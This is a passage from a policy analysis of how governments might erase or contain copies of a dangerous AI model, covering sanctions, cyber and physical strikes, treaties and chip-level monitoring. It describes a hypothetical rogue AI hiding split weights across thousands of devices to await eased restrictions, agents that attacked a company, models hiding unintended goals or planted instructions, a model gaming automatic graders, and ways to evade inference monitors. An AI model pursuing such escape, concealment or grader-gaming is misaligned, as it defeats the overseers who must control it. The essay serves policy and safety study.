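The government would gain more time by acting before the system was released. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the lag measured from public releases understates how long a secret prototype might stay ahead. The government would gain less time if it were also concerned about rival companies' closed models, since several companies usually sell models of similar ability at once. The lag also depends on leading developers continuing to train new models.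 If they all stopped, developers of open models might catch up with the last release and then slow down, because they would have no newer models to follow.

### What a similar score can hide

Interconnects warns that an average over many tests can hide a very large difference on one of them, and that test may measure the ability that worries a government. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 11 points higher than Kimi K3 on a general index, a substantial but unremarkable gain. On Moonshot's internal test of recently discovered flaws in software such as Linux, the success rate rose from 33.3% to 90.5%, according to kv.by's *Moonshot AI выпустила ИИ-модель Kimi K3.1 Pro*.

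Moonshot removed cybersecurity data from the training of the version it published, but that version still solved 81.0% of the problems. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from another Chinese company, solved 85.7%. If a government managed to erase every copy of Kimi K3.1 Pro because of its hacking skill, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash would still be available, and it is slightly better at hacking by this test.

Scores are an even poorer guide to a model's goals or habits. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz writes that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 models and Anthropic's Claude models reach similar top scores on most of the tests OpenAI chose to show. But he finds GPT-6.2 Astra poor at working out what its user wants and inclined to pursue whatever an automatic grader would reward. This is one commentator's judgment, but it shows why an open model three months behind might match a deleted model's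 abilities without sharing the behavior that made people want to delete it.

### Can the know-how be lost?

A long enough ban might do more than delay a rebuild if the people who knew how to do it eventually retired without teaching anyone. MacKenzie and Spinardi made this argument about nuclear weapons in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995). Their argument depends on tacit knowledge, which nobody has written down and perhaps nobody could, so people mostly learn it through practice and from one another. Explicit knowledge can be put in a document that anyone can copy.

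The physicists of the Manhattan Project underestimated how much of this they would need. One of them, Eugene Wigner, advised Edward Teller not to join the Los Alamos laboratory because he thought designing the bomb would be too easy, as the two sociologists recount in The Independent. The laboratory grew to several thousand staff, many working on engineering problems that the physicists had not expected to be hard.

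MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if design work stopped and no new generation learned it, nuclear weapons would be uninvented in "an important (though qualified) sense". A country that wanted them again would have the old documents but would have to reinvent much of the rest. After nuclear testing ended, American weapons laboratories tried to prevent such a loss by using simulations to train new scientists to look after weapons they could not test (Gusterson, 2005). Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, treats the erosion of tacit knowledge as one part of making disarmament permanent, along with dismantling the materials and institutions.

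AI developers have tacit knowledge too, such as a sense of which data to mix or when a training run is going wrong, but a larger share of their know-how is in code. Building a bomb from a blueprint still takes skilled people, whereas a training program that worked last year will repeat most of that work on compatible chips.

AI systems are also taking over some of the skilled work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents' success rate on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, a skill engineers might once have learned from a more experienced colleague, but only 35% of the time at launching them. OpenAI says humans remain central to the work, so some know-how would probably still fade if AI development halted now.

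MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument depends on tacit knowledge being hard to copy. Once a model has learned to do part of an AI researcher's job, that skill is stored in its weights, which are as easy to copy as any other file. Eliminating the know-how would then require erasing every model that can do this research, including those nobody considered dangerous in themselves. Barnett expects restrictions on human researchers to become far less effective if AI systems can automate the research.

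Expertise also takes a long time to disappear. Nuclear weapons designers take decades to retire, and even one country that keeps designing weapons preserves the knowledge. The loss of AI expertise could begin only after restrictions had stopped nearly everyone from training and researching AI systems, and it would have to happen faster than any secret research added new knowledge.

### A dangerous model or a dangerous ability

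Deletion can end a danger specific to one model. For example, an attacker might have planted a hidden instruction in the model, or it might have memorized the passwords to a power company's control system. It might also have acquired a goal that its developers never intended and learned to hide that goal. Another model with the same test scores would not normally have these problems.

Even after the system was deleted, the government would have to find any models that other people had trained from it or on its answers, since they might have inherited the problem. The developer would also have to find out what caused the problem. If an unintended goal came from the training method, repeating the method could produce the goal again in a model with new weights.

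If a system is dangerous because of something it can do, such as design a pathogen, any other model that can do the same is dangerous too. Deleting the system then delays the danger until the next such model appears. A delay of a few months could help if the threat is to software, because defenders can use the time to find and fix the flaws. It would help much less against a new pathogen, since developing and distributing a vaccine usually takes longer.

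Of the two House bills, the AI Kill Switch Act mostly responds to how one system has behaved, while the FRONTIER Act also covers what a model could help someone do. An official who issued an order because of a model's ability would have to be ready to issue another for each new model that reached the same level.

In many cases, the danger will come from both a system's skills and its inclination to misuse them. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were skilled at hacking and willing to break into a real company. Erasing the research model behind most of the attack would remove one system with that inclination, but other models will soon match those skills, if they have not already. Before paying for a worldwide search, a government could test whether other available models can do the same harm, much as Anthropic did after the June order.

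## What can a government do about a copy it cannot reach?

A government that has erased every copy within its reach may still want to act against one in a non-cooperating state. It can make that copy harder to run or attack the computers that hold it. Less forceful measures mostly affect running copies. More forceful ones can destroy a stored copy, but only if the government knows where it is, and they pose a much greater risk to other people.

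### Hosts, payment services and chip suppliers

Even a holder in an unfriendly country often depends on companies elsewhere that a government can pressure. The sites that distribute models are probably the easiest to persuade. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), removing a model from platforms such as GitHub and Hugging Face significantly hinders many casual malicious users. But motivated people can still get the model if somebody has stored or posted it elsewhere.

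A cloud company can switch off a running copy and, if the law allows, erase the customer's stored files, but only if it notices the copy. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) suggests strict identity checks at the services a rogue AI might use, including cloud companies, online financial services and freelance sites such as Upwork. An agent that had to prove it was human might be unable to earn money or rent a server. But a human operator could pass the checks, and a dormant copy on the operator's own drive doesn't need any of these services.

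American law is unclear about when a company may shut out an AI agent. *The Law of Stop* (2026) predicts that disputes will begin with older cases about unwanted computer traffic, which support different conclusions. The California Supreme Court held in one of these cases, *Hamidi*, that an unwanted electronic message is not a trespass if it neither damages the recipient's computer nor impairs how it works. A well-behaved agent that paid its bills might therefore not be trespassing. A company could still rely on its contract with the customer, and a statute could settle the question.

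Some hosting companies advertise that they ignore complaints, but they may have servers in countries that act on complaints. In February 2025, the United States, Britain and Australia sanctioned Zservers, a Russian company that had rented servers to ransomware gangs. Dutch police then seized 127 of its servers in Amsterdam.

A holder who owns the chips doesn't need a host, but chips break. If one in ten failed each year, someone who started with 25 H100s would have about 20 after two years and 18 after three, which is too few to run Kimi K3 at its published size, since that takes at least 20. If suppliers refused to sell replacements, the copy would eventually stop running unless the holder compressed the model or bought smuggled chips.

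### Sanctions and export controls

Sanctions penalize the holder, or the state that protects the holder. The US Treasury can freeze a foreigner's American assets and forbid Americans to do business with that person. It can also threaten to cut foreign banks off from the American financial system if they keep doing business with that person. Sanctions would worry an international company much more than someone like the operators of Garantex, whose customers were mostly in Russia.

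Sanctions can make a copy more expensive to run, but they affect a dormant copy only if they persuade the holder to erase it. A holder who cannot prove the copy is gone may not get the sanctions lifted, and so has less reason to erase it. UN sanctions on Iraq continued until 2003, partly because Iraq could not document the weapons it had destroyed without inspectors present. A government could instead offer to lift sanctions if the holder surrenders something inspectors can count, such as AI chips. That might stop the copy from running in the holder's country, but it would not delete the copy.

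Export controls restrict the supply of chips to a whole country. They can seriously hold back a developer that wants tens of thousands of chips for training, but they are much less likely to keep out the three servers needed to run Kimi K3. Barnett warns that smuggled chips may leave no trace in the financial and shipping records that investigators normally use. Barnett thinks diplomatic or economic pressure, or the threat of force, might be enough to manage a few uncooperative states, but not if they already have large numbers of untracked chips.

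A powerful state can also retaliate, as China did in 2025 when it restricted exports of rare earths during its trade dispute with the United States. Sanctions may face legal challenges at home too. American emergency sanctions law exempts "information or informational materials", and in 2020 two federal judges relied partly on that exemption when they blocked restrictions on TikTok. Someone who wanted to download weights from a sanctioned holder would probably argue that the exemption covers them too.

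### Breaking into the foreign server

A government's hackers could break into the server and erase the weights, whether or not the model was running. They could also alter the weights just enough to ruin the model, in the hope that the holder would copy the damaged file over the backups. They could not directly reach a copy kept offline, such as one on an unplugged drive.

The United States has tried deleting an enemy's files from servers in several countries. In November 2016, its Cyber Command got into accounts that the Islamic State used on those servers, deleted propaganda and locked out the group's administrators. American officials had argued beforehand about whether to warn the host countries, some of which were allies. The group later restored material or moved it to other servers.

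In *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, Sulmeyer (2026) finds that publicly known cyber operations have largely fallen short of strategic expectations and that most have had only tactical uses, though AI is likely to change the reasons for this. Erasing one file on a known server is a tactical task, and a capable agency might well succeed at it. Ensuring that no other copy exists is much harder, and breaking into one server does little to help.

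Governments disagree about whether such an operation is lawful. France says that a cyberattack on computers in its territory can violate its sovereignty even when it falls short of a use of force. Britain said in 2018 that it saw no specific sovereignty rule for cyber operations beyond the ban on intervening in another state's affairs. International law sometimes allows a state to break a rule in response to another state's violation, but sheltering someone who has a model is a violation only if some rule forbids it.

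A government might instead plead necessity, which can excuse an unlawful act that is the only way to prevent a grave and imminent danger. This argument would be stronger if somebody was about to use the copy in an attack than if the copy was in storage. The host state might reject it in either case, particularly if the operation also damaged a hospital's files on the same server.

### Physical attack

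On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates, and a nearby explosion damaged a third in Bahrain. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE* cites the Uptime Institute's view that this was the first confirmed military attack on a cloud company of this size. Iran said it chose the Bahrain site because Amazon hosted American military work there. Several banks, payment companies and a ride-sharing service reported disruptions.

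The attack did erase data. Hindustan Times' *Amazon's AWS unable to restore Bahrain cloud facility, one UAE data zone* (2026) reports that in September Amazon was still unable to restore its Bahrain facility and one of its zones in the Emirates. Markovic's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (2026) reports that customers in both countries had permanently lost data. But Amazon had advised customers to recover from backups in other regions, according to Business Standard's *Amazon Web Services' data centres in UAE, Bahrain damaged by drone strikes*. The holder of a banned model could likewise restore it from a backup on a single portable drive.

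An attacker also has to find the target, and three servers in an office building are easier to hide than a large data center. Mike Chapple, who teaches information technology at the University of Notre Dame, points out in AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026) that large data centers are hard to hide.

The UN Charter forbids the use of force except in self-defense against an armed attack or with the Security Council's authorization. When Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 to stop Iraq from making nuclear weapons, the Council unanimously condemned the attack, and Iraq expanded its weapons program in secret. Barnett thinks military force might be necessary in extreme cases to disrupt AI development, but warns that leaders may be unwilling to commit to it. The case for bombing a stored copy is weaker than the case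 for bombing a reactor, because a reactor takes years to replace, while someone with a backup and spare chips could have the model running again the same day.

### When the system is everywhere

The measures so far depend on the government knowing where the copy is, or at least who has it. The RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) considers a far worse case, in which a rogue AI has spread or is likely to spread around the world and threatens a catastrophe. It examines three responses that the United States might be able to carry out quickly and alone.

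The most destructive option is a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse. A nuclear warhead explodes in space, and the pulse induces high voltages in wires and circuits on the ground. At its peak strength of 50,000 volts per meter, the pulse would put 500 volts across a conductor one centimeter long, enough to ruin many small components. But a windowless building with metal siding would reduce the field inside about tenfold, and many devices have some protection against static electricity. Nobody could know how much equipment would fail without setting off a pulse.

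It would also take about 150 warheads to cover a tenth of the world's land, because one explosion produces more than three quarters of the peak strength over only about 100,000 square kilometers. They could not all go off at once, because the atmosphere needs time to recover between explosions. To other nuclear powers, the attack would look like the start of a nuclear war, and they might respond with their own nuclear weapons. The pulse could also cripple the power grids and communications that people would need to fight whatever remained of the AI. Devices connected to long cables are the most vulnerable, so an unplugged drive would be among the most likely to survive.

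Vermeer's next option is to shut down the internet, which would hinder the AI from spreading and its copies from coordinating. There are three ways to attempt this:

- **Routing.** Networks constantly tell one another which addresses they can reach. If the largest providers withdrew these announcements together, most of the internet would become unreachable. But most of those providers are probably outside the United States, which would need control of nearly all of them at once.
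- **Names.** The domain name system translates website names into numerical addresses. It depends on 13 root servers run by 12 organizations, nine of which have their headquarters in the United States. If all 13 went down, most lookups would probably fail after about a day, once saved records expired. A capable AI could save the numerical addresses and do without names.
- **Cables.** Undersea cables carry more than 99% of traffic between continents, and a few large exchange points handle much of the rest of the internet's long-distance traffic. Disabling the top 10 to 20 exchanges and key groups of cables would cause enormous disruption, but private links, satellites and connections within countries would remain.

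Vermeer considers the name servers the easier target. But none of these methods would remove the AI from any computer, and people would have to organize the cleanup without the internet. The shutdown would also interfere with finance, public safety and the control of power and water systems.

The remaining option is to use other AI systems against the rogue one. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves from computer to computer and use up the processing power the rogue AI needed. A "hunter/killer" AI would break into infected machines and remove the rogue AI. The hunter/killer could have whole data centers at its disposal, while the rogue AI might have only the computers it could break into. But the hunter/killer would need a great deal of independence to keep up, and people might then lose control of it too. Vermeer thinks these tools are more likely to work than a pulse or a shutdown, but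 they are highly speculative.

Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to be reliable, so it is extremely important to prevent such a crisis, and that countries should plan and coordinate before one happens. Only the hunter/killer, of the three, is designed to erase copies, and it could erase only those on computers it could enter.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) explains that cutting off power or networks contains a rogue AI system, but if authorities reconnect everything before they have eliminated it, they lose nearly all the progress they made. The paper describes a hypothetical AI that splits its weights among many people's devices and leaves behind a small program that monitors the news for signs that restrictions are easing. Divided among 10,000 devices, Kimi K3 would take up only 156 MB on each, which few owners would notice. Reassembling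 and running the model might be very slow, and losing a few devices could make it unusable unless there were spare pieces.

Leaving the restrictions in place indefinitely would contain such a system, and replacing the affected computers and network equipment would nearly eliminate it. Gruetzemacher thinks governments are unlikely to do this unless the damage has already come close to threatening human survival.

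### What advisers wanted to know first

RAND has also tested how officials might handle such a crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-hour exercise that was run four times, starting in spring 2025. Participants played the senior officials who advise the US president on national security. Current or former government officials filled 17 of the 50 places across the four runs, and analysts from RAND and elsewhere filled the rest.

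In the first half of the exercise, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second half, set a week later, participants learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack. The agents were spreading worldwide and had begun to take over factories, and nobody understood why.

The participants' advice depended heavily on who they thought was behind the attack. If they blamed China, they regarded the attack as an act of war and wanted to deter further moves, for example against Taiwan. If they blamed terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If they blamed a rogue AI, they wanted China's immediate help to lock down networks. The United States could hardly mobilize against China while asking for its close cooperation, so misidentifying the attacker could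 rule out the response that was needed.

Participants in the RAND exercise also looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as protecting critical infrastructure and isolating data centers that might be compromised. They wanted a back channel to China set up in advance and a way to strike back at the AI. Their ideas ranged from cutting off one data center to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, but they were unsure how best to attack the AI. RAND wrote the scenario with loss of control in mind, so the exercise is evidence of how informed people might reason in a crisis rather than of what would work.

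A government that traced an attack to a single copy of the model on a foreign server might not know whether an intelligence service was running it, a criminal had rented the server, or the model was operating on its own. The host state might help against a criminal, but would probably treat an attack on its own intelligence service as a hostile act.

In an earlier RAND report, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no clear threshold at which a loss of control incident should trigger an emergency response. They recommend that governments and developers agree on a definition of loss of control and criteria for detecting it. They also recommend that governments track computing resources, consider making developers report incidents, and protect whistleblowers. They advise developers to have escalation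 procedures, practice them regularly, and prepare fast, flexible containment measures. The AI Kill Switch Act's list of incidents would supply one threshold, but only for American companies that the bill covers.

### Living with a surviving copy

If none of this removes the copy, a government can still try to limit the harm the copy does. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that prevention alone is not enough once weights are public. Jackson (2026) argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that resilience should be a core part of national AI strategy.

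Repairing weaknesses works best for software. Once a company has fixed a flaw and its customers have installed the fix, no copy of the model can exploit it, including copies nobody knows about. Getting people to install fixes is slow, as Conficker showed, and some industrial computers cannot take them at all. For those computers, Gruetzemacher recommends physical safeguards, such as power-facility shutdown controls that only people can operate. Gruetzemacher also recommends more resilient supplies of food, medicine and power, partly so that leaders could order an emergency shutdown without causing a second disaster.

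Investigators can also watch for signs that someone is using the model, such as fraudulent emails in its usual style. Barnett and colleagues suggest that watermarks and text detectors might help locate a rogue system. But retraining can change a model's style, and a copy that answers one person's questions on a private machine may produce nothing that anyone else sees.

Limiting the copy's access to chips helps most against harms that require many copies, such as fraud on a huge scale, but it does little to stop someone who wants advice from the model. At 100 tokens a second, one copy of Kimi K3 could write a million tokens, as much text as seven or eight books, in under three hours. On rented H100s, that would cost roughly $140 to $220.

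These defenses may be adequate when a government can tolerate some failures. If they stop 99% of 10,000 attempted frauds, 100 still succeed, but banks can refund the victims and learn from the cases. Ordinary hacking is often similar, because a company can restore its files from backups. The same success rate would be much less reassuring against biological weapons. If 20 groups each had a 1% chance of getting past the defenses and starting an epidemic, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 18%.

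Protecting people against a new virus can take much longer than patching software. Companies developed the first COVID-19 vaccines exceptionally fast, but the first authorizations still came about 11 months after the virus's genetic sequence was published, and much of the world waited longer. If a model has already told someone how to make a pathogen, that person can still use the instructions after the model is deleted.

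Defense may also not be enough against a copy that can help build a more capable successor, or against agents that can start new copies faster than authorities remove them. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* argues that if defenders could stop even a superintelligent system whenever it tried to do harm, open-weight models would no longer threaten human survival. Nobody has shown that defenders can do this, and a government that relied on such a defense would have to protect every important target before the successor appeared.

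Even with a model's advice, making a pathogen requires materials, equipment and laboratory skill, so a government has other ways to intervene. Many companies that sell made-to-order DNA check orders against the sequences of known pathogens, and a government could require every such company on its territory to do so. Someone might still get DNA from a supplier abroad that does not check, or make it on a laboratory machine. The government could also stockpile masks and test sewage for new viruses. These measures do not depend on finding the copy, and they would also help against the next model that could give the same advice.

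## What would countries have to agree on?

A government needs other countries' agreement to get copies erased there or to stop people there from running them, though it can stockpile masks and screen DNA orders on its own. Governments could agree to remove a model after somebody finds that it is dangerous, or to stop anyone from training such a model. Most AI companies would prefer a removal treaty, because it would not affect them until something went wrong. But a removal treaty would have to deal with copies that already exist, a problem that a prevention treaty would try to avoid.

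### A treaty to remove dangerous models

Members of a removal treaty would have to agree on which models to remove, and governments disagree about what is dangerous. TechRadar's *'New arena for strategic rivalry'* describes an article in which Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, listed five risks of AI. Most governments would recognize attacks on critical infrastructure as a danger. But Chen also listed "ideological security risk", by which he meant that hostile forces could use AI to spread harmful information and discontent. If the treaty included that criterion, a government could demand that a model be deleted for answering questions about a massacre the government wants to hide.

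Governments might also use the treaty to help their own companies. *How the US and China Can Step Back* (MacCarthy, 2026) reports that China has told users to uninstall Anthropic's models and that several US agencies ban Chinese models, both citing security. These concerns may be sincere, but American companies would gain many customers if a treaty removed their Chinese competitors. Chinese open models account for more than a third of business use on OpenRouter, a service that offers access to many models.

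The treaty could limit such abuse by covering only a few abilities that both sides can test, such as helping a novice make a pathogen. It could also require a government that asks for a model's removal to remove any of its own companies' models that score at least as high on the same test. This would probably deter a government that only wanted to hurt a competitor, but it might also deter one that had a real safety concern and wanted to protect a valuable model of its own.

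Members would also have to warn one another quickly when a dangerous model leaked, ideally within hours. The warning would need to include digital fingerprints of the files and some way to recognize retrained versions. But every foreign intelligence service would learn from it that a powerful model was available, and perhaps where to find it. A government might well prefer to search quietly for a few days first, which could be long enough for the model to spread.

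After a warning, each member country would have to delete the copies in its territory and help the others delete theirs. If every member made it a crime to keep a listed model, police could act on foreign requests that existing treaties let them refuse. The duty to delete would have to override laws that require companies to preserve weights. It would also have to cover copies in ministries and embassies, which foreign courts cannot reach. Members would also have to decide who, if anyone, could keep a copy as evidence.

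Inspectors could check the machines each country declared, but they could not confirm that no other copy existed. A government could erase every copy in its companies' data centers and leave one with its intelligence service. Penalties for refusing to delete a model, such as losing access to AI chips, would not deter a government that expected to keep a copy undetected. A treaty could still remove most copies held by companies and private individuals in member countries, which would leave far fewer places to run the model openly.

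### A treaty to prevent their training

Barnett's plan for restraining AI relies on the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which Barnett wrote with three colleagues at MIRI. Superintelligence here means AI that is substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) had already proposed a worldwide limit on computing for AI, drawing on the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties.

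The newer draft sets limits on the number of operations a developer may use to train a model:

- Above 10^24 operations, training is illegal.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24, the developer must submit its code and data, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site must approve the run in writing.
- Below 10^22, anyone may train a model without permission.
- For further training of a model that already exists, the limit is 10^23.

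These limits are strict. The treaty would ban training altogether above 10^24 operations, while the FRONTIER Act would apply only above 10^26. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model from 2024, took about 3 × 10^24, which is over the treaty's limit. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do than how much computing went into it, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. They set the limit low partly because better training methods could produce more capable models with the same amount of computing.

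To enforce the limits, governments would track AI chips. Anyone with chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s would have to keep them in a declared data center that inspectors could visit. Each country would submit a register of these chips within 120 days of the treaty taking effect and update it at least every 90 days. The register would list the chips' locations and, where possible, serial numbers. Moving chips would normally require 14 days' notice and approval. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors certified its destruction, because an owner could otherwise report working chips as scrap.

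Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals. The chips could perform 10^22 operations in about a week but would need two years to reach 10^24. New chips would be easier to track than old ones because so few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures about 90% of the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML makes a machine needed to produce them.

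The draft would also restrict research into training methods that need less computing, better AI chips, and ways to train one model across many small sites. Without these restrictions, the computing needed to train a dangerous model would keep falling, and inspectors would have to watch smaller and smaller groups of chips. Each country would set up an agency to keep in touch with researchers and punish violations. American and Chinese officials would also interview researchers and place auditors in some organizations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, few enough to keep track of. They admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea.

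The draft treaty would let people keep and use existing models, including the 50 to 100 that developers had trained above the new limit by mid-2025. Scher and colleagues thought it was infeasible to stop people from using models with public weights, and they did not think the models of the time were capable enough to make that necessary. That judgment is now more than a year old, and the best models have since become much better at hacking and AI research. If one of them is already dangerous, limiting training would not be enough, and governments would have to delete it or control who runs it.

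Barnett rates how hard it would be to undo each development that might prevent governments from restraining AI. A country's refusal to accept inspectors is reversible because its leaders may change their minds, but developing or releasing a catastrophically dangerous model is "almost impossible" to reverse. This is a good reason to prefer prevention, especially if nobody can tell in advance which training run will produce such a model.

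The argument against the treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues is that everyone would lose something, even if the danger wasn't real. They acknowledge that it would mean giving up useful abilities, ending the American lead in AI and hurting investors. It would allow exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars, but a better general model might have helped doctors too. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify these losses. Someone who thought the chance was one in 10,000, or that defenders could adapt, might reasonably prefer a removal treaty despite its gaps.

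The draft would also give the United States and China a great deal of power, since they would initially be the only members of its executive council and each would have a veto. Critics could fairly object that a system for tracking chips and interviewing researchers would also be useful to an authoritarian government. Scher and colleagues reply that the current course is worse because it could leave superintelligence in the hands of perhaps one to ten people. They suggest limiting the treaty's powers to narrow purposes, sharing control among countries, and making its work transparent. Their reply is persuasive only if superintelligence is likely to arrive fairly soon.

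### Checking what chips are running

If a dangerous model already exists, governments might have to monitor inference. According to Barnett, monitors could look for forbidden work, such as designing a biological weapon, no matter which model was doing it. Alternatively, they could check that chips run only approved models.

Looking for forbidden work means examining what people ask a model and what it answers. Some AI companies already do this to catch customers who want help with biological weapons, though Scher and colleagues note that it is unclear how thorough this monitoring is. A company that ran a banned model for its own purposes would not want to report itself. If governments did the monitoring instead, they would have access to an enormous number of private conversations, and some would surely abuse that access.

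A list of approved models would require less reading of private conversations. It would also be better than a list of banned ones, because inspectors would not have to recognize a banned model after somebody had compressed or retrained it. Any model that was not on the list would be a violation. Scher and Thiergart describe a way to account for everything a data center's chips do, mainly as a check on training. Applied to inference, it might work like this:

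1. The operator logs each job, including the model it used, the input and the output.
2. Inspectors pick some jobs at random and repeat them with the approved weights, on computers that both countries trust.
3. They compare the outputs. A different model would usually give different answers, although the same model can also vary slightly from one type of chip to another.
4. They add up the logged work and compare it with what the chips could have done in that time, using measurements such as power consumption. Any large gap might be the work of a banned model.

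If 1% of the logged answers came from a banned model and inspectors repeated 500 jobs, the chance that they would pick at least one of those answers is 1 − 0.99^500, or over 99%. A sensible cheater would therefore leave the banned model's work out of the log and hope that nobody noticed the missing chip time. In a data center with 10,000 H100s, a 1% error in the inspectors' estimate of chip time would hide the work of 100 chips, enough for five copies of Kimi K3.

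Small clusters are a bigger problem. The draft treaty's limit for undeclared chips, 16 H100s, also applies to memory, so an undeclared cluster can have up to 1,280 GB. Kimi K3 is too large for that at its published size of 1,560 GB, but someone could compress it by a quarter to make it fit. Some of the Qwen models need only one or two chips. If a model of that size were dangerous, inspectors would have to monitor every small business with an AI server, and perhaps people with gaming computers.

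Governments could lower the limit, but they might be unable to enforce it. Scher and colleagues think it is easy to find a data center with 100,000 chips and probably one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and think groups of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. An owner could also split a model between two small clusters joined by an ordinary network connection, because running a model requires much less communication between chips than training one. Limiting that communication is one of the more promising ways to prevent secret training, but for the same reason it would not stop anyone from running a banned model.

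If monitoring did cover every cluster that could run the model, a surviving copy would be almost useless. Its owner could keep it on a drive for decades without inspectors knowing, but would run a serious risk of getting caught by loading it onto AI chips. Governments could then tolerate not knowing whether hidden copies exist. But they would have to keep monitoring for as long as a copy might survive, and someone could still run the model very slowly on a large ordinary server without AI chips.

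An approved list would also burden people with harmless models. Companies and universities constantly retrain models, and each new version would need approval. Automatic approval for small changes would help, but it might let someone register a retrained copy of the banned model.

### Which checks are ready

The two main surveys of verification methods found no complete system that governments could install now. Scher and Thiergart write that the vast majority of the methods they examined need years of research and development. Baker and colleagues are hopeful that engineers can solve the technical problems, but many of the devices they describe do not exist yet.

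| Method | What it could show | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors counting chips, with security cameras | Declared chips are still where they should be | Possible now, with access |
| Interviews, whistleblower programs and national intelligence | Secret chips, training or copies | Possible now, but with uncertain results |
| Limits on communication between chips | The chips cannot take part in a large training run | Small changes to existing technology |
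| Devices attached to existing chips | What the chips are running | One design could be ready to install in about two years; others need more research |
| Security features inside chips | Where the chips are and what they are running | Years of work, and perhaps new chips |

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop features inside chips that could withstand a government secretly trying to cheat. In late 2025, more than a year after that estimate, they knew of no significant progress.

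The devices could create new dangers. A country would worry that a rival might use monitoring equipment to steal its models, or use a remote off switch to disable its data centers during a war. Baker and colleagues recommend that both sides examine the devices closely and that any use of them for enforcement require approval from several parties. Some methods depend on a small data center that rival countries trust equally, and nobody has built one.

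### Military sites and the START inspections

Governments will be most reluctant to let inspectors into military and intelligence data centers, which are also the safest places to keep a banned model. The best precedent for such inspections is START I, the nuclear arms treaty that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1991. Under the treaty's counting rules, each side had to cut its arsenal to 6,000 deployed warheads on no more than 1,600 missiles and bombers. The two sides exchanged coordinates and diagrams of their weapons sites, shared almost all the data that missiles transmitted during test flights, and carried out hundreds of inspections in the first few years.

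The two sides found ways to check each other's weapons without learning how the weapons worked. When inspectors counted the warheads on a missile, the hosts could cover the warheads to hide their design. Under an earlier treaty on medium-range missiles, each side's inspectors lived outside the other's missile factories for 13 years. They could weigh vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile, and X-ray some of them, but could not enter the factories.

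AI inspectors could use similar methods to count the chips in a military data center, or confirm that the chips were off, without seeing any files. The draft treaty would allow more automated checks and less physical access at sensitive sites. Barnett adds that satellite images, power supplies and records of chip purchases could reveal a good deal from outside. All of this would help enforce limits on training, which takes thousands of chips.

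It would help much less with deletion, because a copy of a model, unlike a missile, can be hidden in a desk, and a single hidden copy would defeat the deletion. START I left each side with so many warheads that a little cheating hardly mattered. Sixty hidden warheads would have added 1% to the permitted arsenal.

Inspections at short notice would not solve this. Under the draft AI treaty, a country would have 24 hours to admit inspectors to a suspected site. Officials could search people and vehicles leaving in the meantime, but the draft does not mention network cables. In that time, a one-gigabit-per-second connection could carry almost seven copies of Kimi K3. The executive council would also have to approve each inspection by consensus, so the United States and China could each block inspections of their own sites. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a better rule, under which an inspection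 goes ahead unless three quarters of its council votes to stop it. Even so, no member requested such an inspection in the convention's first 25 years.

The START system also depended on political goodwill. Inspections under New START, its last successor, stopped during the COVID-19 pandemic in 2020 and never resumed, and the treaty expired in February 2026. If only monitoring kept a banned model from running, its owner could wait for a similar breakdown.

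### Why a country might host a banned model

A country may gain from hosting a model precisely because others have banned it. Customers who still want the model have nowhere else to go, and they bring money and skilled engineers. The host also gets the model's help with research and weapons, while much of the danger falls on other people. In this invented example, the numbers are the gain or loss to one country:

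| | All other countries ban the model | All other countries host it |
|---|---|---|
| This country bans it | 0 | −8 |
| This country hosts it | +4 | −7 |

If the country is the only host, it earns 6 but bears an extra risk worth 2, for a net gain of 4. If every country hosts the model, competition cuts its earnings to 3, and it bears a risk worth 8 from the other hosts plus the 2 from its own copy. The country does better by hosting the model whether or not the others host it, yet every country would be better off if they all banned it than if they all hosted it.

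Other countries can change these numbers. The next table assumes that they all ban the model and adds one measure at a time:

| Measures in force | Payoff from hosting | Payoff from banning |
|---|---|---|
| None | +4 | 0 |
| Treaty members stop selling the host chips | +1 | 0 |
| They also restrict trade with it | −1 | 0 |
| They also share benefits with every country that joins | −1 | +2 |
| They also threaten to attack the data centers | −6 | +2 |

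A shortage of chips halves the host's earnings, and the host loses 2 from the trade restrictions. The shared benefits are worth 2 and might include cheap access to approved models. The host loses an average of 5 from the threat, assuming a 25% chance of an attack that would do 20 in damage.

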